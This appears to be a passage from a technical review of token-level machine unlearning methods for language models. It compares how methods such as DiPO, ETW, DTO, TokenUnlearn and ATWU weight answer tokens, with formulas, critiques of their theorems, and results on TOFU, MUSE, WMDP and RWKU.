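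CATNIP's results on other benchmarks are mixed. In biosecurity unlearning on WMDP without a retain term, it lowered WMDP accuracy to 28% and kept MMLU at 51%, whereas WGA and SatImp lowered WMDP accuracy to 24–25% but reduced MMLU to near chance. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, CATNIP passed the forget-quality threshold only on the 1% task, and its model utility on the 5% task was 0.42, compared with 0.52 for WGA.

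### A preference between distributions

NPO dropped the preferred answer because a forget set doesn't contain one. In *Distribution Preference Optimization*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a good replacement answer is hard to write because there are endless possible answers, whereas the next token always comes from a finite vocabulary. Their method, DiPO, therefore defines a preference between two next-token distributions at every position and builds both from the model's own logits.

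Let $z$ be the vector of logits at one position. DiPO makes a copy $m$ that keeps only the highest logits, for example the top 5%, and sets the others to zero. Subtracting or adding a multiple of $m$ gives the two distributions:

$$\pi_{\text{forget}}=\text{softmax}(z-\alpha m),\qquad \pi_{\text{memory}}=\text{softmax}(z+\alpha m).$$

The first is the preferred distribution. Write $D(\pi\,\|\,p_\theta)$ for the KL divergence from a distribution to the current model, summed over the answer's positions. The loss is

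$$L_{\text{DiPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[D(\pi_{\text{memory}}\|p_\theta)-D(\pi_{\text{forget}}\|p_\theta)+c\big]\Big)\Big],$$

where $c$ is the same difference with its sign reversed and the reference model in place of $p_\theta$, so the bracket starts at zero. Training moves the model away from the memory distribution and towards the preferred one.

The derivative of $D(\pi\,\|\,p_\theta)$ with respect to the logit of token $v$ is $p_v-\pi(v)$. If both target distributions stay fixed during an update, the two $p_v$ terms cancel, and the step raises each logit in proportion to $\pi_{\text{forget}}(v)-\pi_{\text{memory}}(v)$. A simple example uses three words with logits 10, 8 and 7, ignores the rest of the vocabulary, and sets $\alpha=0.5$.

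| Word | Current probability | Preferred | Memory | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karachi | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.94 | −0.31 |
| Lahore | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.05 | +0.18 |
| Oxford | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.01 | +0.13 |

Gradient ascent would raise the logit of "Lahore" 2.7 times as much as that of "Oxford", but here the factor is only 1.4. The freed probability spreads more evenly, which should weaken the squeezing effect.

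DiPO does not select which words to forget. It uses the forget answer only to supply contexts and does not treat the correct token differently from other tokens. In "University of Karachi", it lowers the probability of "of" after "University" just as it lowers the probability of "Karachi" after "of". Qin and colleagues reply that suppressing a few likely tokens is unlikely to bring out sensitive ones, because the vocabulary is so large. This addresses leaks but not grammar, so the retain term has to protect ordinary English. That term uses the same pair of distributions on retain examples, with their roles reversed. The targets are also partly arbitrary, because adding 5 to every logit changes $m$, and therefore both targets, without changing the model's probabilities.

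On TOFU's 10% task, DiPO reached a forget quality of 0.86 and a model utility of 0.57, against 0.45 and 0.55 for NPO with a retain term. Both forget quality scores are p-values far above 0.05, so the test distinguishes neither model from the retrained one. DiPO's stability during training is a more useful difference in practice. Its forget quality stayed near its peak in the second half of training, while that of several other methods declined. Replacing DiPO's retain term with ordinary training on the retain set reduced forget quality on the 10% task to 0.00003, so the result depends on using DiPO's forget and retain terms together.

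On the MUSE news articles, DiPO preserved most of the retained knowledge, scoring 51.5 compared with 54.3 for the original model and 40.5 for NPO with a retain term. But its score for knowledge of the forget set fell only from 62.9 to 53.2, while the retrained model scored 33.1. In one printed example, the model was asked which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, and it replied that her earlier works were in English and her newer ones in Chinese. Qin and colleagues count this as forgetting, which is a loose standard because English was the fact to be forgotten.

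### Entropy as a sign of information

After "University" there is one likely continuation, and after "University of" there are many. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, use this difference to weight tokens. Their method, Entropy-guided Token Weighting (ETW), computes the entropy of the model's prediction at each position,

$$H_k=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v,$$

and scales the entropies so that the weights of an answer's $n$ tokens add up to $n$:

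$$w_k=\frac{n\,H_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}H_j}.$$

These weights multiply the terms of ordinary gradient ascent. A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the distribution before the entropy calculation.

Entropy depends on both the correct token's probability $p$ and how the model distributes the remaining $1-p$. It is lowest when a single alternative has all of the remainder and highest when the remainder is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary $V$. The two extremes differ by $(1-p)\log(|V|-1)$. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and $p=0.5$, entropy can be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.6. At $p=0.99$ the range shrinks to between 0.06 and 0.17, so for well-memorised text entropy is nearly a function of $p$. Small differences in entropy still matter because of the scaling. A word with probability 0.9999 and a single alternative has an entropy of about 0.001, so a name at 0.99 gets more than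 50 times its weight.

Koh and colleagues checked the signal against the hand-made labels of Yang and colleagues on TOFU's 10% forget set. They measured how often a score ranks a labelled token above an unlabelled one, where 0.5 is chance. The best confidence-based weight, $1-p$, scored 0.66, and entropy scored at least 0.06 higher. The weights of WGA and TNPO were no better than chance. Koh and colleagues also tried a language parser that picks out nouns or named entities, but it repeatedly selected names that the answer repeats from the question.

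In an answer saying that an author's parents were a waitress and an optometrist, ETW put its largest weights on the fragments "Wait" and "Opt". Once the model has written "Opt", the rest of the word is nearly certain to follow. Penalising only the first fragment may be enough to stop the model from naming the profession.

On the 10% task with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the original model gave the labelled tokens an average probability of 0.957. A model retrained without the authors to be forgotten still gave them 0.415, because the preceding words of the answer make many of them easy to guess. ETW matched the retrained model at 0.415 and WGA came close at 0.422, while NPO left the average at 0.568 and gradient ascent at 0.578. Driving these probabilities to zero would therefore go well beyond the effect of retraining.

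| TOFU 10% task | Forget quality, 1B | Utility lost, 1B | Forget quality, Llama-2-7B | Utility lost, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.002 | 4.3% | $7\times10^{-7}$ | 1.3% |
| NPO | 0.09 | 6.6% | 0.47 | 6.3% |
| WGA | 0.005 | 5.4% | $6\times10^{-8}$ | 1.7% |
| ETW | 0.32 | 3.5% | 0.01 | 1.8% |

ETW was better than NPO on both measures in the small model, but in the larger model it missed the 0.05 threshold that NPO passed. Koh and colleagues chose each method's settings by a combined score of forget quality and utility, and ETW's best temperature varied with the size of the forget set. On WMDP, they compared models that had all lost about ten points of MMLU accuracy. ETW and the named-entity parser reached the same biosecurity accuracy, 36.5%, and the parser did slightly better on cybersecurity.

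Because the scaling makes the weights always add up to $n$, ETW can move the penalty around within an answer but never reduce the total. The early results do not show this drawback. ETW uses importance weighting without saturation weighting, and its loss has no lower bound.

### Finding the words that trigger a memory

Changing a word and watching the effect gives a different kind of signal from any single prediction. *Direct Token Optimization* builds on earlier memorisation research in which altering one token of a passage could stop a model from reciting the rest. The method (DTO) splits each forget sequence into a prefix and a suffix, normally the last quarter. It replaces one prefix token at a time with a symbol such as "#" and adds up the loss of log-probability over the suffix:

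$$\Delta_r=\sum_{t>q}\Big[\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid \tilde y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $q$ is the last position of the prefix and $\tilde y$ is the sequence with token $r$ replaced. DTO applies gradient ascent to the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. At all other positions, a KL term keeps the predictions close to those of the original model. DTO alternates between the two updates after removing the overlap between their gradients. It needs only the forget set and the original model.

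The score measures how much a word helps the model recall later words, not whether the word is secret. In a TOFU answer about the genre of the author Nikolai Abilov, DTO selected the author's name and the word "celebrated", whereas ChatGPT selected the genre. DTO could not have selected the genre because it was in the suffix, and it cannot select "Cambridge", the last word of the answer about Hina Ameen, for the same reason. Worse, the KL term covers every non-target token, so it trains the model to keep predicting "Cambridge" when the preceding words are correct.

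This may explain the results on the Harry Potter books in MUSE. With the KL term, the score for verbatim copying fell only from 99.7 to 88.4, and knowledge of the books did not fall. Without the KL term, copying fell to 19.3 and knowledge of the books fell from 45.9 to 22.8, but knowledge the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 68.4 to 57.1.

DTO did better on short answers. On TOFU's 1% task with Llama-2-7B, it reached a forget quality of 0.77, or 0.92 without the KL term, while none of the compared methods exceeded 0.10. Unlearning lowered model utility from 0.63 to 0.60. On the 5% task, forget quality was 0.09, still above the threshold, but utility fell from 0.63 to 0.44. The published abstract of *Direct Token Optimization* reports an improvement in forget quality of up to 16.8 times, but this is a ratio of p-values and doesn't measure how much more a model has forgotten.

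TPO, which uses ChatGPT's labels, still scored better where a comparison was possible. On the 1% task with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, DTO scored 0.26 for forget quality and 0.42 for utility, while TPO's published scores were 0.55 and 0.61. The two methods also use different losses, so the labels are not the only possible cause of the gap.

### Masking the question

TokenUnlearn, which Wu and Zhou published in May 2026, alters the question instead of the answer. If the model needs the question to predict a word, they reason, then the word probably depends on the knowledge to be removed. The procedure has five steps:

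1. A language parser marks the nouns in the question, and the method masks them all.
2. The model reads the true answer twice, once after the original question $x$ and once after the masked question $\tilde x$. The attribution score of each answer token is the absolute change in its log-probability,
$$\Delta_k=\big|\log p(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})-\log p(y_k\mid\tilde x,y_{<k})\big|.$$
3. The method also computes the entropy $H_k$ at each position, given the original question. Wu and Zhou include it to catch facts that the model has learned only weakly.
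4. It rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 within each answer and combines them as
$$\phi_k=0.7\,\bar\Delta_k+0.3\,\bar H_k.$$
5. The fifth of the tokens with the highest $\phi_k$ get a weight of 1, and the rest get 0.

A softer version gives every token a weight proportional to $e^{\phi_k/0.5}$, with the weights adding up to 1. Since $\phi_k$ lies between 0 and 1, no token can get more than about 7.4 times the weight of another. Either version works with several forget losses, each paired with a KL term on retain data.

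Wu and Zhou tested four losses on TOFU's 10% task. The table shows extraction strength on the retain set and then on the forget set. (RMU works on internal representations, so its token version selects positions at which to scramble them.)

| Loss | Llama-2-7B, all tokens | Llama-2-7B, top 20% | Qwen-3-8B, all tokens | Qwen-3-8B, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.84 / 0.81 | – | 0.88 / 0.90 | – |
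| Gradient ascent | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.63 / 0.07 | 0.45 / 0.17 | 0.66 / 0.12 |
| WGA | 0.64 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.09 | 0.58 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.07 |
| NPO | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.08 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.64 / 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.30 / 0.17 | 0.43 / 0.07 | 0.40 / 0.14 | 0.58 / 0.08 |

Selection improved both scores in all eight comparisons, and also in the smaller Phi-1.5. The soft weights usually helped somewhat less. The gains were smaller on WMDP, where Wu and Zhou masked noun phrases in the hazardous passages. With NPO on Llama-2-7B, biosecurity accuracy fell from 34.7% to 32.8%, and MMLU rose from 54.8% to 56.9%.

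The large gain for NPO may not come from selection alone. As printed, the token-level loss compares each token with the reference model separately, as TNPO does. Wu and Zhou write that setting all weights to 1 recovers the sequence-level method, but for NPO this gives TNPO's loss. If their baseline was standard NPO, the change from 0.47/0.21 to 0.66/0.08 reflects both selection and a separate saturation weight for each token. In the 2025 experiments of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, using separate saturation weights roughly tripled retention on the 5% task without selection. Gradient ascent and WGA avoid this ambiguity because their losses were already sums over tokens. On Llama-2-7B, selection added 0.21 to retention under gradient ascent but only 0.04 under WGA, which already stops penalising forgotten tokens.

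Hard selection also changes the size of the update. In an answer of 50 tokens, the weights add up to 50 in the baseline, 10 under hard selection and 1 under soft weighting. The retain term keeps the same coefficient throughout, so it counts for relatively more when the forget term shrinks. Wu and Zhou acknowledge the change and say it amplifies the signal for each selected token, but the printed formula leaves each selected token's weight at 1 and drops the others. They did not run a control that penalised a random fifth of the tokens, which would have separated the effect of the choice of tokens from the effect of the update's size.

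Some evidence from other work suggests that a smaller update isn't enough. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on the 5% task, penalising a random tenth of the tokens preserved less of the retain set than penalising all of them. Forgetting also improved in Wu and Zhou's table, which a weaker penalty alone would not be expected to cause.

Their ablation varied the share of tokens selected under WGA. Selecting the top 20% worked best. Selecting 10% left more of the forget set intact, and selecting 60% gave scores of about 0.63 and 0.13, almost the same as using all tokens. Retention stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 as entropy's share of the token score varied from 10% to 60%.

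Wu and Zhou did not test relearning, in which brief retraining of the unlearned model may bring the knowledge back. They note that penalising so few tokens may leave traces that such an attack could exploit. Low extraction strength doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that exact recall has failed.

### The signal-to-noise argument

Wu and Zhou also offer a theorem to explain why selection should help. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the loss at token $k$, and suppose the space of possible weight changes divides into two perpendicular parts. Movement within $U$ removes the targeted knowledge, and movement within $U^\perp$ only disturbs other abilities. Writing $P$ for projection onto a part, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update $\hat g=\sum_k w_kg_k$ is

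$$\text{SNR}(\hat g)=\frac{\lVert P_U\,\hat g\rVert^2}{\lVert P_{U^\perp}\,\hat g\rVert^2}.$$

The theorem's main assumption is that the expected gradient lies entirely in $U$ for a set $K$ of critical tokens and entirely in $U^\perp$ for all the others. A second assumption limits how strongly the noise of different tokens is correlated, with $\rho$ as the limit. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the expected noise is then at most

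$$\big(1+\rho(T-1)\big)\sum_{k}w_k^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert P_{U^\perp}g_k\rVert^2.$$

If every token contributes equal noise, restricting the weights to the critical tokens should improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about $T/|K|$. The sum then has $|K|$ terms instead of the $T$ terms under uniform weights, and the expected signal stays the same because the dropped tokens carried none. For Ameen's answer, with five critical words out of 25, this would be a fivefold gain.

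The main assumption already contains most of this conclusion. If non-critical tokens contribute nothing to forgetting on average, leaving them out removes their noise without losing any expected signal. The assumption that gradients in real models divide this way needs evidence. The proof also takes the ratio of two upper bounds, which is weak evidence about the true ratio. If the noise from different tokens partly cancelled, the noise in the full sum could be lower than its bound.

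Earlier experiments roughly test the assumption, and both halves of it look doubtful. When Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the unwanted words, the model still lost most of its utility, so the gradients of critical tokens evidently affect other abilities. If a penalty on "Karachi" also affects what the model knows about a retained author who studied there, the same direction causes both the forgetting and the damage.

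Structural tokens may also contribute to forgetting, contrary to the other half of the claim. Yang and colleagues penalised only unimportant tokens and still brought extraction strength on the forget set to zero on the two larger tasks, though this is weak evidence because the metric is so strict. DTO's premise that early words trigger later facts also suggests that structural tokens matter, since a gradient that suppresses such a trigger can make the fact harder to reach even if the word is not secret.

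The method needs only the weaker claim that critical tokens produce more forgetting per unit of damage than other tokens. The results under gradient ascent are compatible with this claim, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The method's benefit also depends on selecting the right tokens. Wu and Zhou argue that the masking score approximates the length of a token's gradient within $U$, but their proof sketch again assumes that factual tokens update the knowledge and structural tokens update the syntax.

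### Where confidence, entropy and masking disagree

Ameen's answer repeats her name before it gives the universities, which greatly affects masking. The numbers below are invented but plausible for a model that has memorised the answer. The combined score follows TokenUnlearn's formula, rescaled over these five words only.

| Word | Probability | Entropy | Probability, question masked | Shift in log-probability | Combined score |
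|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hina | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 6.90 | 0.74 |
| completed | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| of | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Karachi | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Cambridge | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Confidence weights such as WGA's are highest for "of" because the model is most certain of it. Entropy corrects this by ranking "Karachi" well above "of", but it ranks "completed" higher still because "earned" or "received" would have fit equally well. Uncertainty between synonyms raises entropy just as uncertainty about facts does.

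Masking ranks "Hina" first because the model can no longer copy the name from the question. By the time the model reaches "Karachi", however, "Hina Ameen" has already appeared in the answer, which TokenUnlearn leaves unmasked, so the model can still recall the university. "Geology" would probably score high for the same reason as the name. Copied words could therefore take three of the five places in the top fifth of the 25 words.

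Masking would work much better if the answer began with "She", because the model would have no other clue to the author's identity. The probability of "Karachi" might then fall from 0.95 to 0.05, a shift of 2.9 in log-probability. Masking should also succeed on the TOFU question that describes a geology author born in Karachi and asks for the author's name. Without the description, the model is unlikely to predict "Hina". Entropy might miss that name if the model has memorised it thoroughly.

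Masking also handles "Cambridge" better than confidence or entropy does. If the model would guess such a famous university for almost anyone, the word stays likely after masking and gets a low score. That score is correct when unlearning is judged against a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Confidence and entropy can't be used to distinguish a memorised "Cambridge" from a guessed one when the model's predictions look the same in both cases.

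The signals diverge again once unlearning has reduced the probability of "Karachi" to 0.001. A confidence weight is then close to zero. Entropy falls if the model now predicts "Lahore" with near certainty, but it rises if several cities share the probability, and ETW then penalises the forgotten word more than before. The masking score can also stay high. If removing the question raises the word's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, its log-probability shifts by 2.3, and the word still counts as critical because the score takes the absolute value. Choosing tokens by entropy or masking therefore still requires a loss that fades as each token is forgotten, as WGA's does.

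## Learning the weights during unlearning, and a test with oracle labels, 2026

Researchers fixed the confidence, entropy and masking rules before unlearning began. In June 2026, Yüce and colleagues proposed learning the token weights during unlearning instead. Their method, Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), treats a token as forget-specific if the model can stop producing it without doing worse on the retain set. They also compared eight ways of weighting tokens using the same evaluation and measured how much nearly perfect labels would help.

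### Retain conflict

Write $R(\theta)$ for the retain loss and $R^*$ for its lowest possible value. Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the forget loss on token $i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ for the lowest value that this loss can take on any token. The retain conflict of a set $A$ of forget tokens is

$$\kappa(A)=\min_\theta\Big[R(\theta)-R^*+\sum_{i\in A}\big(\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_{\min}\big)\Big].$$

This is the smallest combined shortfall that any single model can have on two goals, doing well on the retain set and forgetting every token in $A$. A model that never saw Hina Ameen's biography can do as well as possible on the other authors while giving "Karachi" a low probability, so "Karachi" should have almost no conflict. The conflict should be large for "of" after "University", because a model that avoids it there will also write the other biographies badly.

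The theory assumes that the forget set splits into forget-specific tokens and structural tokens. It also assumes that one model can forget all the forget-specific tokens at once with a conflict of at most $\varepsilon$, while each structural token by itself has a conflict of at least $\varepsilon+\delta$, for some positive $\delta$.

Computing these conflicts directly would take a separate training run for every token. Yüce and colleagues therefore choose the tokens and the model together. Each of the $N$ forget tokens gets a label $z_i$ of 0 or 1, and the problem is to minimise

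$$R(\theta)+\sum_i z_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i z_i=\rho N,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of tokens to select. The forget loss is never positive, so without this budget, selecting every token would always give the lowest total.

By their recovery theorem, every global minimum selects only forget-specific tokens if $\rho$ is no larger than the true share of such tokens, and selects exactly the forget-specific tokens if $\rho$ equals that share. In the proof, the best model for a fixed selection $A$ reaches a total of $R^*+\rho N\ell_{\min}+\kappa(A)$. The first two terms are the same for every selection of that size, so the selection with the least conflict minimizes the total. A selection of only forget-specific tokens has a conflict of at most $\varepsilon$, because removing tokens from a set can't increase its conflict. A selection with even one structural token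 has a conflict of at least $\varepsilon+\delta$.

Like Wu and Zhou's theorem, this one depends heavily on its assumption, which is open to doubt. A model with billions of parameters could learn to avoid "of" in the answer about Ameen and write it normally everywhere else, much as it memorised her biography. Suppressing "of" in that answer would then barely affect the model's other text, and the two groups of tokens would overlap. A short training run is unlikely to produce such a model, but in that case the difference between the tokens comes from the path that training takes, which the theorem doesn't cover. Yüce and colleagues expect the clean split to hold only approximately in natural language.

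### A scorer inside the model

To make the problem trainable, ATWU lets the labels take any value between 0 and 1 and adds two terms to the loss:

$$\lambda_H\sum_i H(z_i)+\lambda_\rho\Big(\frac1N\sum_i z_i-\rho\Big)^2,\qquad H(z)=-z\log z-(1-z)\log(1-z).$$

The label entropy $H(z)$, unlike the entropy ETW uses, is not computed from next-token predictions. It is highest at $z=0.5$ and zero at both ends, so the first term pushes each label towards 0 or 1. The second term keeps the average label close to the budget. With large enough coefficients, the relaxed problem has the same solutions as the original one. But for ten thousand forget tokens the proof requires a $\lambda_\rho$ in the tens of billions, and the experiments used 15, so in practice the terms influence the labels without enforcing either constraint.

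The budget applies to the forget set as a whole, so it can select no tokens from an answer that contains nothing sensitive. Wu and Zhou select the top fifth of tokens in every answer, even when none are sensitive. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* found that some answers in TOFU's forget sets contain no sensitive tokens.

ATWU doesn't store a separate label for each token. It computes the label from the model's hidden representation $h_i$ at that token,

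$$z_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i),$$

where the vector $w$ is the only new thing to learn. It starts at zero, so every token begins with a score of 0.5. A single direction in the representation space turns out to be enough to tell the two kinds of token apart. When Yüce and colleagues trained such a scorer on outside labels, it separated them well after about a fifth of one pass over TOFU's 10% forget set.

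Without labels, training alternates between the language model and the scorer. The model trains for several steps with the scores fixed, and then the scorer trains with the model frozen. The retain loss doesn't contain $w$, so it is constant while the scorer trains. The scorer can therefore learn about retain conflict only indirectly, from how earlier steps changed the probabilities of the forget tokens.

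In one experiment, Yüce and colleagues trained the scorer against the original model, which had memorised the forget set. The scorer failed to find the secret words because nearly every token had a probability close to 1, which left too little difference to learn from. Against a model trained only on the retain set, the same objective picked out "Hsiao", "Yun-Hwa" and "community" in an answer about the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa. During unlearning, the original model becomes more like the retain-only model, and the scorer improves as it does.

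Ablations on TOFU's 10% task support this account, though they come from an earlier version of the code, in which the full method scored about ten points lower. All figures here are net scores, which subtract the damage to retained knowledge from the forgetting:

- Updating the scorer every five model steps gave 66.6 and every ten steps 63.4, but updating it at every step gave only 31.1.
- A scorer trained beforehand on the original model and then frozen gave 26.1.
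- A scorer taken from a finished ATWU run, frozen and used in a fresh run gave 71.6.

The last result means the weights can stay fixed during unlearning, as long as they come from a model that has already been through it. Of the added terms, the budget mattered most. The method removed at least 65% of the forget-set score with the budget and at most 52% without it.

### A forget loss with a floor

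The theorem needs a forget loss that is bounded below, which rules out gradient ascent. ATWU builds on the loss

$$\ell=p^{\beta}\log p,$$

where $p$ is the token's probability. It looks like WGA, but it matters whether training differentiates through the factor $p^\beta$. WGA holds the factor fixed, so the gradient is always $p^\beta\,\nabla\log p$ and each step lowers the token's probability. Differentiating the whole expression gives

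$$\nabla\ell=p^{\beta}\,(1+\beta\log p)\,\nabla\log p.$$

The bracket is zero at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$, where the loss reaches its minimum of $-1/(e\beta)$. Below that probability the bracket changes sign, and training raises the token's probability again.

| Probability of the token | Factor held fixed, $\beta=7$ | Differentiated through, $\beta=7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
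| 0.8 | 0.21 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | −0.030 |

Yüce and colleagues used $\beta=7$ on TOFU, which puts the minimum at a probability of 0.87, and $\beta=2.25$ on RWKU, which puts it at 0.64. A model that gives "Karachi" a probability of 0.87 will still output "Karachi". ATWU's models forgot far more than that, which is easier to explain if training held the factor fixed, as WGA does. In that case training does not minimise the loss in the theorem, and the theorem motivates the method more than it describes it. If training did differentiate through the factor, reaching the minimum would not amount to forgetting.

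The final version also puts the score into the exponent, so a token's term becomes $z\,p^{\beta z}\log p$. This changes nothing for a score of exactly 0 or 1. For a token with an uncertain score, it makes the update stronger once the token has started to lose probability, although Yüce and colleagues describe it as gentler. With the factor held fixed, a token with a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.5 has a weight of $0.5\times0.5^{3.5}=0.044$, about eleven times the $0.5\times0.5^{7}=0.004$ it would have with the ordinary exponent.

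### Scoring answers with a judge and paraphrases

The evaluation follows *Unlearning That Lasts*, which replaced word overlap with a language model that judges whether a reply contains the correct answer. On 360 replies, this judge agreed with people much better than ROUGE-L did. Other language models also write rewordings of each question, and the test presents each rewording both alone and after three question-answer pairs from the retain set, which encourage the model to answer. A fact counts as forgotten only if no attempt elicits the correct answer. Compared with asking once, this raised the share of facts that unlearned models still revealed by up to 43 percentage points on a set of little-known historical facts and by 6 to 28 points on RWKU.

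For retained facts, the score is the average over rewordings, because the model should recall these facts reliably. The protocol also tests whether the model can still write. A judge compares its replies to general instructions with the original model's, and a win rate of 50 means they are equally good. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can miss damage to the model's writing.

Yüce and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, and it agreed with human annotators on about 96% of 440 replies. They report changes relative to the original model. For the one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's 10% task, the forget-set score fell from 93.1 to 14.5 under ATWU, a reduction of 84.4%. The retain-set score fell from 43.0 to 40.3, a loss of 6.3%. The difference, 78.1, is the net score. (Their name for the first percentage is "forget quality", but it has nothing to do with TOFU's p-value.)

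This scale rewards erasing a fact more than imitating a model retrained without it. Many TOFU questions are yes-or-no questions, and a model never trained on the fact may guess right on at least one of several rewordings, which counts as remembering. A model that always refuses gets a perfect forgetting score. The tables include no retrained model, so it is unclear how the classical target of unlearning would score.

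### Eight ways of weighting tokens

The next table combines two tests on the 10% task. Ranking accuracy is the percentage chance that a method scores a forget-specific token above a structural one in the same answer, with the two kinds of token identified by Zhou and colleagues' ChatGPT labels. The other columns show results for the one-billion-parameter model.

| Method | What sets the weights | Ranking accuracy | Forgetting | Retain loss | Net score |
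|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | nothing, all equal | 50 | 37.8 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Selective Unlearning, large model | two assistant models | 54–63 | 31.3 | 4.1 | 27.2 |
| FUNDIAL | nouns | 67–68 | 40.9 | 5.6 | 35.4 |
| SEUL | low probability | 54–63 | 42.6 | 6.9 | 35.6 |
| ETW | entropy | 67–68 | 48.7 | 9.3 | 39.4 |
| Selective Unlearning, n-gram | two word-count models | 54–63 | 55.4 | 15.8 | 39.7 |
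| WGA | saturation | 33 | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| NPO | one weight per answer | – | 56.0 | 1.4 | 54.6 |
| SatImp | saturation and $1-p$ | 67–68 | 64.7 | 4.1 | 60.7 |
| ATWU | learned scorer | 75 | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |

WGA's weights rank tokens worse than chance because the model is most confident about words like "of". Reversing its ranking would give 67, about what the importance part of SatImp achieves by using $1-p$. ATWU's 75 is the best result and varies least between answers, but a structural token still outranks a forget-specific one a quarter of the time. The printed examples look better than that average. In an answer about an author's parents, the scorer marked the professions but not the words around them. It also gave high scores to "Michael Phelps" and "swimming" in a TOFU-style answer it had not been trained on.

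Methods that ranked tokens better did not reliably unlearn better. WGA ranked tokens worst but had a higher net score than five methods that ranked them better. NPO, which doesn't distinguish between tokens, beat every token-weighted method except SatImp and ATWU.

How well FUNDIAL compares with ATWU depends heavily on the metric. FUNDIAL applies its penalty only to nouns and trains the model towards softened versions of its own predictions. Its extraction strength was 0.759 on the retain set and 0.047 on the forget set, a gap of 0.712, almost the same as ATWU's 0.717. With the judge, its net score was 35.4, less than half of ATWU's. The FUNDIAL model no longer recited the original sentences, but it often gave the facts when the question was reworded. Most earlier papers on token weights relied on extraction strength, so their rankings may not hold under the judge.

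### Perfect labels and the wrong loss

Yüce and colleagues tested whether the main difficulty is finding the right tokens, in which case correct labels should solve it. They used Zhou and colleagues' labels as oracle labels, with weights of 1 and 0. The table gives net scores for the same model and task.

| Forget loss | No selection | Oracle labels | ATWU's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.8 | 39.5 | 27.2 |
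| Saturating loss | 41.5 (WGA) | 86.2 | 58.5 |
| Saturating loss, score in exponent | – | 86.2 | 78.1 |

Gradient ascent with oracle labels scored slightly lower than WGA with no selection. When the saturating loss replaced gradient ascent, the same labels gave 86.2, the best score in the experiment. Selection alone adds about 15 points and saturation alone about 17, so the combination would reach 56 if the two effects were additive. It scored 30 points higher than that, so each change seems to remove an obstacle that limits the other.

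Gradient ascent with oracle labels forgot too little. It removed only 47.4% of the forget-set score, while MMLU and the win rate stayed at or above the original model's level. This is consistent with the point Yüce and colleagues stress, that saturation prevents over-forgetting. A loss without a floor ruins the model if its coefficient is large, so a safe setting has to be weak, whereas a saturating loss can push hard at the start because it stops by itself. In the main comparison, the tuned forget coefficient was 0.12 for ordinary gradient ascent and 3 for ATWU.

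Zhou and colleagues also got disappointing results when they ran NPO on only the labelled words, but their run apparently lacked a retain term. This experiment included one, so a missing retain term can't fully explain why labels fall short.

In the last column, the learned scores reached 58.5 with the same saturating loss, slightly below SatImp's 60.7, even though SatImp computes its importance weight with a one-line formula. ATWU led only when the score was also used in the exponent, which raised forgetting from 61.9% to 84.4% and retain loss from 3.4% to 6.3%. These increases would be expected if the change keeps the penalty active longer on half-selected tokens. It is unknown whether SatImp's importance weight would gain as much from a similar change.

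WGA's tuned exponent was 2.14 and ATWU's was 7, so the cells of the table may differ in more than their token weights. The labels also suit the test unusually well, because ChatGPT marked the words that answer the question and the judge checks whether a reply contains that answer. For a news article or a novel, where no question defines what is secret, oracle labels would be harder to construct and might help less.

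### Larger models and better-tuned rivals

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's 10% task and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini on RWKU, with ten public figures to unlearn at once. RWKU is harder in one respect, because its forget set consists of paragraphs while its test consists of questions.

| Method | TOFU, net score | TOFU, win rate | RWKU, net score | RWKU, win rate |
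|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 22.4 | 48.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 48.5 | 8.5 | 33.5 |
| SimNPO | 62.8 | 50.5 | 22.1 | 45.5 |
| WGA | 62.1 | 60.0 | 51.9 | 41.0 |
| SatImp | 75.6 | 53.5 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 85.9 | 50.5 | – | – |
| JensUn | 88.3 | 11.0 | 49.3 | 46.5 |
| ATWU | 91.7 | 58.0 | 58.7 | 46.0 |

ATWU has the highest net score on both benchmarks, but on TOFU the next two methods don't weight tokens by importance. JensUn, from *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model to answer "No idea", and here it ruined the model's general writing, although it had kept a win rate of 48 in its own paper, on different data. On the same TOFU task with the small model, JensUn's net score was 82.8, above ATWU's 78.1, but the writing was again badly damaged, so a high net score doesn't rule out this kind of damage.

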